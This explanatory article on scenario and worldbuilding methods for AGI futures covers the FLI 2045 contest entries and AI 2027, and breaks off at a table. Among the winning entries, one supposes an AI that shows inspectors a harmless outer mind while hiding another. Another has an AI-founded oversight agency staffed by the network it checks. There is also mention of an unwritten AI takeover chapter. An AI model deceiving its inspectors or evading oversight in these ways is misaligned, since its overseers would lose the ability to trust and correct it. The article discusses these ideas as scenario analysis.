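# Scenario and worldbuilding methods for imagining futures with artificial general intelligence

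## What scenarios and worldbuilding are

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people at most or all cognitive tasks. Researchers, think tanks and campaign groups write detailed accounts of futures with AGI to set goals, test plans or warn of dangers. They take their methods from futures studies, a field with roots in the military and corporate planning of the 1950s and 1960s. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu, 2024) explains that the field's practitioners say "futures" in the plural because they try to project a range of possible courses of events, without claiming to predict a single one.

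A scenario is a coherent account of how the future could unfold, with or without a probability. *Defining scenario* (Spaniol, 2018) found considerable confusion among scholars about the term and traced the complaint back to 1991. Part of the confusion is that "scenario" can mean either a picture of a future state or the course of events that leads there (Börjeson et al., 2006, *Scenario types and techniques*). *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich et al., 2025) reviewed 59 computing papers from the past decade and found that they share no common terminology, using "speculative design", "what-if scenarios" and "scenario building" for overlapping practices.

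A forecast is a statement of what will happen, usually with a date or a probability. A plan is a set of actions that somebody intends to take to reach a goal. Worldbuilding means inventing an internally consistent world, with its history, institutions and daily life.

### One question in four forms

Suppose that four people each take up the question "when and how does AGI arrive?"

Forecasters give dates and probabilities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) collects several such forecasts for RAND, an American research organisation. Language models drafted the review and staff checked it. In early 2026, the median forecast for AGI on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was about 2033. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 2047 for the year when there would be an even chance that machines outperform humans at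 every task. Forecasters consider how AGI might arrive mainly to justify the date, and their forecasts can later be compared with what happened.

A scenario writer supposes a course of events and follows it through. For example, a company might automate most of its own research in 2029 and keep quiet about it for four months, until a rival government learns of it from a leaked memo. The sequence is what matters, because it shows who knows what at each point and who can still act. The writer doesn't have to think 2029 is the most likely year.

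A planner has to decide what to do. Sarma and colleagues recommend that government agencies choose, in advance, observable triggers for revisiting their assumptions, such as AI systems completing multiweek software projects on their own, or evidence that AI systems do more than half of all AI research. A plan like this has an owner and can fail. Shell, the oil company with the best-known scenarios in business, keeps its scenarios separate from its plans. It says the scenarios may influence strategy as one input among many, but are not its business plan or its predictions.

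A worldbuilder is likely to start later, perhaps in 2045, when AGI is ten years old, and work out who owns the systems, how courts treat evidence from them, how a nurse spends her shift and what children still learn at school. The arrival of AGI is part of this world's history and has to be consistent with the rest of it. If one company had built AGI in secret, the courts and schools of 2045 would probably differ from those in a world where thirty countries had built it together.

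DeWeerd (1973), in *A Contextual Approach to Scenario Construction*, drew a similar distinction for military planning. He separated the "context", the whole background of a political or military problem, from the scenario, the events that lead up to a particular crisis. He complained that defence analysts usually wrote a scenario for whatever war or crisis the client had already picked, and he wanted them to establish a solid context first.

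Scenarios can also come first, with a world then built for each. Haqq-Misra and colleagues wanted to know what Earth's technology might look like to a distant astronomer in a thousand years. They used morphological analysis, which means listing the main uncertainties and their possible values, then keeping only the consistent combinations. For society at large they allowed two kinds of economy (scarcity or none), four kinds of rule (by one, by few, by all, by nobody) and two kinds of social order (hierarchical or distributed), for 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 combinations. They set up a separate grid for technology, threw out contradictory pairings and merged similar ones until ten scenarios remained. They then built a world for each scenario, starting from how its inhabitants meet their needs.

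This discipline separates worldbuilding as a research method from ordinary science fiction. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024), a survey of ways to think about AI's future, credits novelists and film-makers with unbridled imagination but notes that they have to entertain, lean towards AI with a body because robots are easier to show, and are not held to account if they mislead.

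### Where the methods come from

Herman Kahn, who analysed nuclear war at RAND, developed the scenario as a planning method. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward*, a review by RAND researchers, dates the formal term to RAND in the late 1950s. In 1961 Kahn founded the Hudson Institute, a think tank whose paper *The Use of Scenarios* defines scenarios as attempts to describe in some detail a hypothetical sequence of events that could plausibly lead to a given situation. The paper recommends them both as a remedy for "carry-over" thinking, the habit of assuming that the future will resemble the present, and as artificial case histories where real ones are scarce, as they were for nuclear war.

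Critics objected that only a paranoid mind could invent such plots, and that a scenario remote from reality could mislead people. The Hudson essay answers the first objection by arguing that planners have a duty to study how things go wrong. It answers the second by arguing that nobody should use a scenario to predict the future, so mistakes in the details matter less. The second answer works only as long as readers remember that the scenario is not a prediction.

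Shell brought the method into business. Jimmy Davidson and Ted Newland began studying alternative futures there in 1967, with Pierre Wack and with help from the Hudson Institute, according to Polytechnique Insights' *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis*. Wack had edited a magazine and then headed planning at Shell's French company. Harvard Business Review (2013) describes his speciality as plausible stories about the wider world in which Shell did business. The team had its first oil-price scenarios by mid-1971, two years before the oil crisis. Wack (1985) explains in *Scenarios* that the method changed because forecasts had worked reasonably well in the stable 1950s and 1960s, but forecasters' errors became more frequent and sometimes enormous from the early 1970s.

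The story of Shell's scenarios has become exaggerated over time. The magazine strategy+business credits them with alerting directors to the price shocks of 1973 and 1979, the oil-market collapse of 1986 and the fall of the Soviet Union, but it also reports that the company often ignored the warnings. The historian Jenny Andersson, in *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), argues that Shell also used the scenarios to persuade, in reply to what the oil-exporting countries and the Club of Rome, a group that warned about the limits of economic growth, were saying about oil. Both accounts can be true, since a company that commissions stories about the future will tend to commission some that suit it. Barnett and colleagues cite the point that scenarios are always selective and political.

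Backcasting starts from a desired end state and works backwards to the steps that would lead to it. The Canadian researcher John Robinson gave it that name in 1982, in work on energy policy, though the idea is older. The Hudson Institute's *Choosing a Perspective on the Future* describes a similar approach in which the analyst picks a future to reach or to avoid, such as world government or total arms control, and asks what could bring it about. This approach allows some rather implausible steps because the exercise draws attention to an unlikely but very important event. Teachers of backcasting now tend to be stricter. Aalto University's course material, for example, tells students to work backwards "within the bounds of the possible".

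Worldbuilding came to futures studies from fiction, film and games. Peter von Stackelberg and Alex McDowell, the production designer of the film *Minority Report*, argued for using it there in the *Journal of Futures Studies* in 2015.

### Predictive, exploratory and normative scenarios

Börjeson and colleagues sort scenarios into three types by what the user needs to know, then divide each type in two. FoAM's *Scenario methods*, a practitioners' guide, uses the same scheme. The AGI examples in the table are illustrations.

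| Type | The user's question | Two kinds | Examples with AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive | What will happen? | Forecast: the likely outcome. What-if: the outcome if a named event occurs | The median date of AGI; the same date if chip supplies fall by half |
| Exploratory | What can happen? | External: forces beyond the user's control. Strategic: results of the user's own choices | How a small country fares when AGI arrives abroad; how it fares if it builds its own data centres |
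| Normative | How can we reach a target? | Preserving: adjust present institutions. Transforming: replace those that stand in the way | Cheap AI-designed medicines through existing health systems; the same medicines through a new world body |

The predictive row is contentious. Börjeson and colleagues admit that early scenario developers such as Kahn would have refused to call a prediction a scenario, and they include predictions only because so many practitioners use the word that way. Work on AGI also mixes forecasts and scenarios. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario forecast that presents their best guess as a dated, step-by-step story. Sarma and colleagues want officials to treat forecasts as if they were scenarios. They argue that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how probable it is, and that officials could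 prepare for early AGI in the same way.

Each of the three types has its own standard for judging a future. A future is plausible if it is consistent with known science, human behaviour and the starting situation, probable if it is likely to happen, and desirable if somebody wants it, which raises the question of who. People most often confuse plausible with probable, because adding detail makes a story more convincing but less likely. A story of forty events, each with a 95 percent chance of following from the ones before, has only about a 13 percent chance of coming true (0.95^40). A low probability does not disqualify a scenario, however. The Hudson essay on scenarios counts plausibility as a great virtue but warns analysts against keeping to the most conventional cases, because events regularly happen that most observers would have found implausible beforehand.

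### AGI, superintelligence and takeoff

The definition of AGI at the head of this section doesn't specify how capable a system must be, and each exercise sets its own threshold. Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions in current use. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". Kokotajlo's group adopted a stricter standard for its forecasting model, requiring AI to at least match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI with a well-educated adult across ten areas such as memory and reasoning. On their scale, GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent. Other definitions are based on effects rather than ability, such as calling AI "transformative" if it changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

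Superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. Writers call takeoff fast or slow but define those terms differently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls it fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months to years, and slow if it lasts decades to centuries. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, calls it slow if economic output doubles over four years before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year, so even this "slow" takeoff would be extremely rapid by historical standards. A three-year takeoff could be slow by Christiano's definition and moderate by Bostrom's.

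### Why AGI strains ordinary methods

Shell's planners could study a century of oil prices, but AGI has no precedent, so historical analogies give limited help. Nor have any AGI forecasts come due that would show whose judgement to trust. The Hudson essay on perspectives distinguishes the known odds of fair dice from the uncertainty of an unexplored continent, where the observer may not know the possible outcomes or even what counts as success. It suggests that probabilities given under the second kind of uncertainty may describe little more than the beliefs of the people who state them. That criticism fits the later parts of a scenario, after AI has overtaken its makers, but it is too harsh on AGI forecasting as a whole, since trends in computing power and investment are measurable.

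Differing definitions add to the disagreement. In the 2023 survey, researchers forecast machines that outperform humans at every task by 2047 and the full automation of labour by 2116, though a casual reader might take the two for the same thing. Sarma and colleagues also separate the moment a capability first exists, probably inside one company, from its wide deployment and from its measurable effect on society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. In crisis games that RAND ran in 2024, participants' policy advice varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had. Clearer terms would not end the disagreement, because people in the same organisation still reach very different conclusions from the same data.

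The hardest problem is that AI may speed up its own development. Extrapolating a trend assumes that its causes will stay much the same, but an AI system that does AI research changes those causes. In Tom Davidson's model of this feedback, AI could go from slightly helping researchers to replacing them in a few years, rather than the decades one might have expected. Others expect shortages of hardware, data or theoretical insight to slow progress, so that superintelligence might arrive ten years or more after AI research is fully automated. Two authors who agree about everything up to the first automated laboratory can therefore describe very different worlds five years later. In February 2026 OpenAI called GPT-5.3-Codex its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself", but this is a company's description of its own product and does not establish how large the speed-up is.

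### Five approaches

Avin concludes that no single tool for exploring AI's future is better than all the others. Five are in use for AGI:

- Worldbuilding a future people would want, as entrants did in a contest run by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, gives readers a goal concrete enough to argue over.
- Writing one detailed forecast as a story makes its authors commit themselves to causes and dates that others can check.
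- Writing a recommended path sets out the steps that its authors want governments and companies to take.
- Comparing several contrasting futures helps planners find policies that hold up in more than one of them.
- Playing a crisis out with people in roles gives decision-makers practice and exposes disagreements before a real emergency does.

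## Worldbuilding a future people would want

In January 2022 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) offered more than $100,000 in prizes for detailed, hopeful accounts of a 2045 in which AGI had existed for at least five years. FLI is best known for its warnings about human extinction, but its announcement, *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes*, described preventing catastrophes as only half of its mission. The contest grew largely out of the other half, which is to promote technologies that benefit life on Earth.

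### The case for describing a good future

Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova, who organised the contest, argued for it in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI's Worldbuilding Contest* (2022). Aguirre says that people who want children or a particular career make choices that bring those things closer, even though life rarely goes to plan. He thinks societies can do the same but have lately fallen out of the habit, and have come to treat technology and capitalism as forces that carry everyone along.

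Aguirre doesn't expect anyone to live in the world they invent, because too much will change in twenty years. But a picture of 2045 lets people look for the first steps towards it now, while knowing only what to avoid gives them little guidance, because the many futures without the catastrophe differ greatly. He compares this to raising children, where parents have to imagine accidents to prevent them but will overlook their child's opportunities if they imagine nothing else.

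Yelizarova considers a hopeful future much harder to imagine than a bad one, because the author has to solve problems that a bad future can leave unsolved. A novelist can end the world with a single failure to control an AI system, but one who depicts a good 2045 has to explain who controlled the system, why rival governments went along, and how people made a living afterwards.

FLI said that several of its policy initiatives had come out of a 2019 worldbuilding event, though it did not name them, and it hoped the contest would lead to more. It also wanted to meet people outside its usual circle, especially artists and writers, and to find better ways of talking to the public about AI.

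Aguirre's argument depends on some agreement about the goal, and Yelizarova admitted that even agreeing on a future is a "huge, huge challenge". The contest avoided this problem by collecting many worlds without choosing one for everybody. Yelizarova's own argument doesn't require agreement, and readers can test it by checking the entries for answers that the entrants didn't have before.

### Seven ground rules

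Entrants could invent almost anything, provided that their world was plausible, was one people would want, and kept to seven ground rules:

1. The year is 2045.
2. AGI has existed for at least five years.
3. Technology is advancing rapidly, and AI is transforming one sector after another.
4. The United States, the European Union and China have kept a steady but uneasy balance of power.
5. India, Africa and South America are rising quickly.
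6. There have been no major wars or other global catastrophes.
7. The world is not dystopian, and its prospects are good.

Yelizarova defined AGI as AI at least as good as a human at every task, a stricter standard than OpenAI's "most economically valuable work". She said 2045 was close enough for most people alive today to imagine themselves living then. The third rule let specialists in medicine, transport or finance write about their own field. The fourth and fifth kept the global distribution of power roughly as it is now, and Aguirre said they excluded both a single world government and a world of many tiny states. He called the rule against wars and catastrophes partly conservative and partly optimistic.

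These are a lot of assumptions for an exercise in imagination, and readers objected. An organiser replied beneath the announcement that the team had followed a "conservative spirit of 'varying one thing at a time'". They introduced AGI and kept the rest of the world fairly close to the present so that entrants could concentrate on AGI's effects. The organiser said the team wanted a scenario that was "interesting (AGI) but not too interesting", and that later rounds might try more radical assumptions.

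The rules also excluded the easiest solutions. If entrants had been free to choose the politics as well, they could have removed the danger of an arms race by starting with a world government. Under the rules, they had to work out how three wary powers could live through the arrival of AGI without a war. In a note added on 21 January 2022, the Future of Life Institute said that this was the purpose of the rules, because avoiding upheaval as AGI arrives is the problem people will face. Aguirre acknowledged a tension between a technology that can replace most human labour and a world that still looks familiar, and he considered resolving it part of the entrants' job. Some readers thought it could not be resolved, and one warned that entrants would get their happy endings by assuming luck with things nobody controls, such as the speed of takeoff.

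### What entrants had to produce

Each entry had four parts, which had to be consistent with one another.

The timeline ran from 2022 to 2045, with at least two events and one data point for every year. An event might be a new treaty or invention, and a data point might be a 25 percent rise in economic output. Judges marked down shorter timelines and disqualified any that covered fewer than ten years. This format makes it hard to skip the awkward period between today and the good future, because a blank year is easy to spot.

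Entrants then wrote two short stories of 750 to 1,000 words, each about a day in one person's life in 2045. The stories tested the world from a resident's point of view, since an institution that sounds sensible in a timeline may look quite different to someone who has to deal with it.

The third part was a set of written answers, most of them limited to 250 words. The announcement lists 14 prompts, although dw2 (2022), in *Timeline to 2045*, a blog post by an entrant, counts 13. The first few dealt directly with AI:

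- how people had kept AGI safe and under control
- whether one system was far more powerful than the rest, or many were about equal
- how the world had avoided arms races and wars
- who made national decisions in the United States, the European Union and China, and whether AI had changed that

For other prompts, entrants had to describe a major problem that AI had solved, a new social institution, an important technology other than AI, changes in how governments regulated new technology, one industry that AI had transformed, and how people found fulfilment. Several prompts required measurable results. Entrants had to compare wealth inequality with its 2022 level and give the life expectancy of the richest 1 percent and the poorest 20 percent. They also had to say which human rights people enjoyed more fully than in 2022 and which less, first in the United States and then in a country of their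 choice. The question about rights was a good safeguard against propaganda, because entrants had to name something that had got worse in their hopeful worlds.

The last part was an original piece of art, music or video, no longer than five minutes. Some potential entrants complained that writing was their only talent, and the organisers encouraged people to form teams.

The prizes also encouraged people to enter in larger teams. First prize was $20,000, and there were two second prizes of $10,000, five third prizes of $2,000 and ten fourth prizes of $1,000. The judges could award up to five more prizes of $2,000 each for anything they especially liked. These base amounts add up to at most $70,000, but larger teams received more. A team of five received double, so five people who came first would have shared $40,000, or $8,000 each.

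Entries closed on 15 April 2022. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition*, 144 teams took part, with 352 people from 44 countries, and 20 entries reached the final. The Millennium Project (2022), which won one of the fourth prizes, reported about 500 registrations, so fewer than a third of those who registered finished. The amount of work involved makes that unsurprising, but it probably favoured people who already had the time and inclination to think about AGI.

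The finalists' worlds shared little beyond the contest's rules. Jackson Wagner, a finalist, reviewed them in *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest*. A Kenyan team imagined "digital nations" that replaced today's political divisions. Another entry included a four-page comic about a society that chose its government by lot and used AI to talk with animals. In Wagner's own world, governments adopted prediction markets, where people bet on the results of policies, and so became competent enough to handle AI. Other countries copied the reforms because they wanted the same economic growth.

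### Bridging Demonstration

Mako Yass, who lives in Auckland and has a background in programming and analytic philosophy, won first prize on his own with *Bridging Demonstration*, which the Future of Life Institute (FLI) later presented as *To Light*. In the episode of FLI's *Imagine* podcast about his world, he said he had entered mainly because other people were explaining why nobody could satisfy the rules. He thought they had a good point but had left some gaps he could get through.

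Yass assumes that AI is dangerous by default. He expects that training ever more powerful systems will at some point, and quite abruptly, produce one that makes its own plans and that people can no longer switch off. Argument alone hasn't persuaded governments to prepare for this, so researchers in his world give them a demonstration. He calls the method "demoncatting", short for demonstrating a cataclysmic trajectory, and it has four steps:

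1. Researchers build tools that find where an AI system stores its knowledge and decode the format. They look for patterns that any well-informed mind should contain, such as the sky being blue and lying above the sea, and use these as a key to the rest.
2. They find the process through which the system puts questions to itself, and feed in questions of their own. The system should answer truthfully because it doesn't know that anybody else is asking.
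3. They ask what it expects to happen. One question is whether, if it had free access to the internet, anything like human beings would still be walking around in an Earth-like place a hundred years later.
4. If the answer is no, they take it to world leaders.

An AI system predicts human extinction, which frightens governments into forming an alliance, the Allied World for Strong Artificial Intelligence. Every advanced AI laboratory has to join. Virtual reality makes the alliance easier to run. By 2037 the average user wears a headset the size of ordinary glasses for almost 90 percent of their waking hours, and Yass hopes that rival organisations would struggle to keep secrets or race one another if their staff spent all day in what was effectively the same room. The alliance builds a safe AGI.

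The AGI in Yass's story doesn't remain in charge. He reasons that an AI which truly wanted what people want would hand control back to them, and in the story it gradually merges with humanity. Everybody receives an equal share of humanity's future resources, along with excellent financial advice, so that wealth stays evenly spread. He isn't sure the advice would be enough, and leaves open whether society would have to keep redistributing wealth.

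Daily life in 2045 has changed almost completely. Drones shaped like doves deliver free sachets of Brightmoss, an AI-designed living medicine that cures most diseases and greatly extends life. People can also undergo "tempering", which moves a mind into a tougher and more capable form, and some then build huge structures around the sun. Others refuse these technologies and continue to age and die in low-technology communities, where Brightmoss is rumoured to resemble a flesh-eating fungus. Yass sets one of his two stories there. He thinks a good future must leave room for people who refuse, but he regards each of their deaths as a tragedy. The main problem left in his world is therefore how to persuade them.

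The second step is the weakest, as Yass knew. An AI system that expected an inspection might build a harmless outer mind for researchers to read and hide a smaller one until it had a chance to act. He had no way to prevent this and had set the possibility aside to meet the deadline. In the interview he added that language models make the problem worse because they "know how to lie before they know how to care what the truth is".

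His partial answer is that although a reassuring result would prove nothing, one clear and frightening result would be enough to persuade governments. Even that could mislead them, since a system might predict few biological humans in a thousand years because people had chosen to change their bodies. He was less serious about the difficulty of agreeing on how an AI should combine everyone's wishes. In his timeline, delegates from around the world settle this in a week of relaxed discussion, which he admitted was a joke.

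His experience still gives Yelizarova's argument some support. Yass said that before the contest he could see no solution to the international side of the problem and just hoped companies would do the right thing. Afterwards he had one possible solution, though it wasn't guaranteed to work. This is only one winner's account, given to the organisation that awarded him the prize, but he also identified the flaw in his idea, which would have been hard to do if he had left it vague.

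### Core Central

Seven researchers from the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence shared second place for their world, *Core Central*. CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) calls the same world *Meraki*. Each member began with their own topics, and the team then had to fit the pieces together. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher on the team, said in their episode of the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* series that this made the world feel more realistic because no single story dominated it.

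In one imagined future, a supercomputer beneath Marie Byrd Land, an unclaimed part of Antarctica, houses Core Central, the head of a worldwide AI network. Core Central oversees other Cores for continents, regions, and subjects such as health and education. These Cores need considerable independence because signals take time to cross the planet, and the delay is very long for an AI that thinks so fast. John Burden, who studies AI risk, based this arrangement on the octopus, which has much of its nervous system in its arms.

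Most people rarely notice the Cores, which are too alien to talk to. They deal with Avatars, often cheerful embodied characters who work as teachers, doctors, therapists and diplomats. Many people no longer need to work, so they study or take up hobbies. The network collects a great deal of personal data, although Burden assumed that people could opt out. Political leaks of that data still happen. Some citizens campaign for local AI systems that would be less intelligent but independent of the network.

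Alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people want, helps keep the network safe. Early scares about runaway AI lead to a vast increase in its funding. One result is "intent analysis", which examines both a system's goal and how it plans to reach it. Burden explained it with a story about an AI system that removes unlicensed music from the internet, notices that people also remember unlicensed music, and starts deleting it from their memories. Anybody who could read the system's plan would have been alarmed, even though its goal sounded harmless.

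The second safeguard is the Preservation and Alignment Organisation, a United Nations agency with human and Avatar staff. It watches for Cores that drift from their purpose and makes sure Core Central considers the values of different cultures. Burden expected Core Central to remove any Core that went wrong.

The agency is less independent than it sounds, because an AI system founded it and its Avatar staff take instructions from the network they are supposed to check. Burden also pointed out that the agency can keep a safe system safe but cannot make an unsafe one safe. Everything therefore depends on intent analysis, which nobody yet knows how to do. He accepted that a system able to deceive itself about its intentions might defeat this analysis. The team described the institutions in detail but mostly assumed that the technical problem would be solved.

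Power becomes steadily more centralised. Countries that let the network help them govern become visibly better off, so their neighbours' leaders find it hard to refuse, and by 2043 every government has joined. The timeline ends in 2045 with the world about to vote on a single government. The team started with the three rival powers that the rules required and made them less important over the following decades.

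Burden said he was still unsure how he felt about countries having to join to avoid falling behind. He thought a world government could be tremendously helpful or tremendously risky, and that the obvious danger was totalitarianism. He preferred a single AGI because two with slightly different values might fight over how best to help humanity, with humanity caught between them. His colleague Lara Mani, who studies how to communicate risk, liked world unity as a goal but did not know how realistic it was.

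Mani also said that several team members, who studied disasters for a living, had hardly ever tried to imagine a good future. They held back for much of the process before relaxing. This fits Yelizarova's claim that hopeful futures are harder to write, although the team may simply have lacked practice.

### Hall of Mirrors

*Hall of Mirrors*, which won a third prize, only barely counts as "aspirational". Michael Vassar, a former president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, supplied most of the vision. Bryce Hidysmith wrote the stories and music, and Matija Franklin, a doctoral student working on AI ethics, helped Vassar judge which ideas were too strange to keep.

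In Vassar's world, people keep AGI safe by hardly using it. The only AGI is Siren, which the AI company DeepMind holds under strict quarantine. Siren has composed music and written books on a few carefully chosen subjects. DeepMind screens everyone who comes near it and continues to monitor people who have only heard its music. Nobody builds a rival because computing is expensive, experts are rare, political disputes have cut off funding, and most of the public can't tell Siren from ordinary AI. In his episode of the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* podcast, Vassar said that giving Siren more than the tiniest influence would end the world almost immediately. He thought quarantine was necessary unless people could make thousands of years of progress in philosophy within twenty years.

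Ordinary AI transforms everything else. It could replace nearly all office workers, but most organisations keep them on for political and personal reasons. These workers spend their days on office politics and recover with AI therapists. Children learn at home, four or five times faster than they do now, and schools are empty. Travel is cheap, energy is almost free, and medicine is much better.

People have also lost any shared sense of what is true. The products that reach them first in childhood draw them into separate media bubbles, where most stay. The largest bubble is Chinese, with a revived Confucian culture in which machines coach people to show proper gratitude to their parents. Vassar guessed that the second largest might consist of hundreds of millions of people trapped in pornographic worlds under the effective control of AI.

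In the United States, only Microsoft, Amazon, Tesla and Walmart can still organise anything on a large scale. Politicians influence their supporters but pass few laws. The dollar collapses in the 2030s, and most people owe more than they own. Cryptocurrency hides wealth so well that kidnapping gangs keep the best records of who is rich, and start-ups buy those records to find investors.

Vassar called this close to the best case. He thought such a society was more than 70 percent likely to fall apart well before it reached the state he described. He also thought it "extremely contrived" for AGI to arrive even as quickly as it does in his story and for people to handle it carefully enough to have a real chance of surviving. His best guess was that humanity survives, because AGI takes much longer. He tried to avoid any assumption with less than about a 10 percent chance of being true. That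 limit is generous, since three independent assumptions at 10 percent each have only a one in a thousand chance of all being true.

Many readers would probably not want to live in this world, and might wonder how it satisfied the rule against dystopias. But it shows a danger in asking for hopeful futures. A society can be rich, healthy and at peace, and so do well on most of the contest's measurable questions, while its members have little idea what is going on. The other two worlds largely avoid this problem.

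### After the contest

FLI announced the winners at the end of June 2022. It had considered working with screenwriters on films based on the winning worlds, or placing the short stories in well-known publications. It later released a podcast series, *Imagine A World*, with one episode for each of the eight worlds that won first, second or third prize. The host, Guillaume Riesen, asked the winners about their ideas, their influences and what they had found difficult. The episode about Yass's world came out on 26 September 2023 (Future of Life Institute, 2023). FLI did not endorse any of the worlds. It asked listeners whether they would want to live in each one and, if not, what they would prefer, which fits Aguirre's hope of starting a discussion about goals.

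Other people pursue similar work under the name "existential hope", a phrase that Mani credits to Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord. It is meant as a counterpart to existential risk, so that people who warn of extinction also describe what humanity could gain. FLI published an article called *Planning for Existential Hope* in December 2018, three years before the contest. Allison Duettmann, president of the Foresight Institute, which runs programmes on emerging technologies, helped create the website Existentialhope.com.

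The Future of Life Institute has since issued starker warnings. Alongside the contest, it now lists a public statement against unsafe superintelligence and *Control Inversion*, a study in which Aguirre argues that superintelligent agents would absorb power rather than grant it. If he is right, the governments in *Core Central* made a serious mistake by letting the network in.

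## Writing one detailed forecast as a story

Scenario forecasters start from the present and write down what they think will happen next. They then take that as given, ask what would follow, and continue until they reach an ending. Entrants in the Future of Life Institute's contest, by contrast, knew what kind of 2045 they had to reach and looked for a way to get there. The best-known scenario forecast about AGI is *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues.

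### The case for telling the whole story

Kokotajlo had made a large part of the argument in an earlier story, *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021). He complained that most serious conversation about the future of AI was too abstract. He quoted Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, who wanted somebody to describe the world year by year until AI began to improve itself explosively. Shlegeris admitted he couldn't write even one consistent version unless the takeoff was ridiculously fast.

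A dated story has to include the steps leading to an outcome, which claims like "AI will take over" or "takeoff will be slow" can leave out. Kokotajlo told Clara Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that writing these steps down can change his mind in either direction. He sometimes finds that a future he had dismissed as crazy makes sense at every step, or that one he expected has plot holes he can't fix. Writing also raises questions he hadn't considered. To fill in the year 2026, for example, he had to work out what chatbots would say once millions of people were asking them about their feelings.

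Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, said in a podcast interview (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Filan, 2026) that a concrete scenario lets critics point to the step they reject and helps people who agree with it decide what to work on. He also said that readers find a story more compelling than an abstract argument and are more likely to finish it. A bad forecast gains as much from this as a good one.

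The last argument is that specific predictions make forecasters accountable, because people can check years later who was right. Kokotajlo accepts that the added detail makes a story less likely to come true, and he recommends such stories as a complement to ordinary forecasting. In 2021 he asked anyone who held his mistakes against him to produce an equally detailed and more accurate story of their own from the same year. That is a fair way to compare two storytellers, but it doesn't show that a story is better than a short list of forecasts with probabilities, which readers can score without arguing about which details mattered.

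### What 2026 Looks Like

Kokotajlo published the story in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, while he worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation. He wrote a history of 2022, assumed that it had happened, wrote a history of 2023 on that basis, and repeated this up to 2026. He pointed out that most authors decide on an ending and arrange events to reach it, whereas real events aren't arranged to entertain anyone or prove a point. In several places what he had written seemed implausible to him, but he couldn't think of anything more plausible and moved on.

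The technical part of the story is a series of small steps. Companies turn systems that predict text into chatbots, then let the chatbots write notes to themselves to reason through problems in stages. Next, they combine several systems into what Kokotajlo called "bureaucracies", in which one system hands parts of a task to others. By 2026 these have become useful assistants. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had only asked what the obvious next step was each time, and that he was lucky with some of the exact years. The technical part held up much better than his account of AI propaganda.

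The story stops in 2026 because Kokotajlo never finished the 2027 chapter he had drafted, in which AI takes over. He found the takeover difficult and confusing to write. He later worried that readers who didn't expect AGI for twenty years or more had found the published chapters reasonable without noticing where they led. He thought the AI systems in his 2026 were already close to being able to speed up AI research, and his median date for AGI when he wrote the story was around 2029. Readers can evidently accept every step of a gradual story and miss its conclusion if the author leaves out the last chapter, which *AI 2027* included.

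### How the team made AI 2027

Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI after writing the first story, then left and founded the AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group. In early 2024, Lifland wrote the first draft of what became *AI 2027*, with some help from Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen, who had founded an advocacy group for AI safety, joined about six months later. Romeo Dean, a computer science student at Harvard, worked part-time on computing power and security. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts, including the last, to make them more engaging, and Lifland thinks this was probably a large part of why the scenario succeeded.

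The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* explains that the team wrote the period up to mid-2025, then each following period until it reached an ending, and then scrapped everything and did it again. The team says it wasn't trying to reach any particular ending. Writing forwards makes it harder to slip in a convenient event, but it can't remove the team's existing view that AI might soon become very dangerous.

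To find mistakes before publication, the team ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people took roles such as a government or an AI company and decided how to respond as events unfolded. The team also collected feedback from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts. The acknowledgements on the AI Futures Project's team page include both Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who recommended the scenario, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims that AGI is close, though reviewing a draft does not imply agreeing with it.

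After publication, the team offered $100 for any error, at least $250 for an argument that would have substantially changed the story, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. It also offered to bet against people who disagreed with its forecasts.

Five research supplements accompany the story:

- The compute forecast estimates how much computing power AI companies will have and how they will use it.
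- The timelines forecast estimates when the leading company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task its best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply.
- The takeoff forecast estimates how long it will take to get from there to superintelligence.
- The AI goals forecast considers what such systems might end up wanting.
- The security forecast considers whether spies could steal a system's weights, the numbers that store everything it has learned.

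### The plot

The leading company in the story is OpenBrain, invented to avoid singling out a real one. Its American rivals are three to nine months behind. In 2025 its AI agents can order a burrito or edit a spreadsheet, though they often bungle the job. OpenBrain concentrates on systems that can help with AI research so that it can build the next system sooner.

The most important number in the story is the "AI R&D progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress on algorithms in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier includes the time it takes to run experiments. It doesn't include progress from buying more computing power, which AI 2027 estimates is about half of the total.

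| Date in the story | System | What it can do | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
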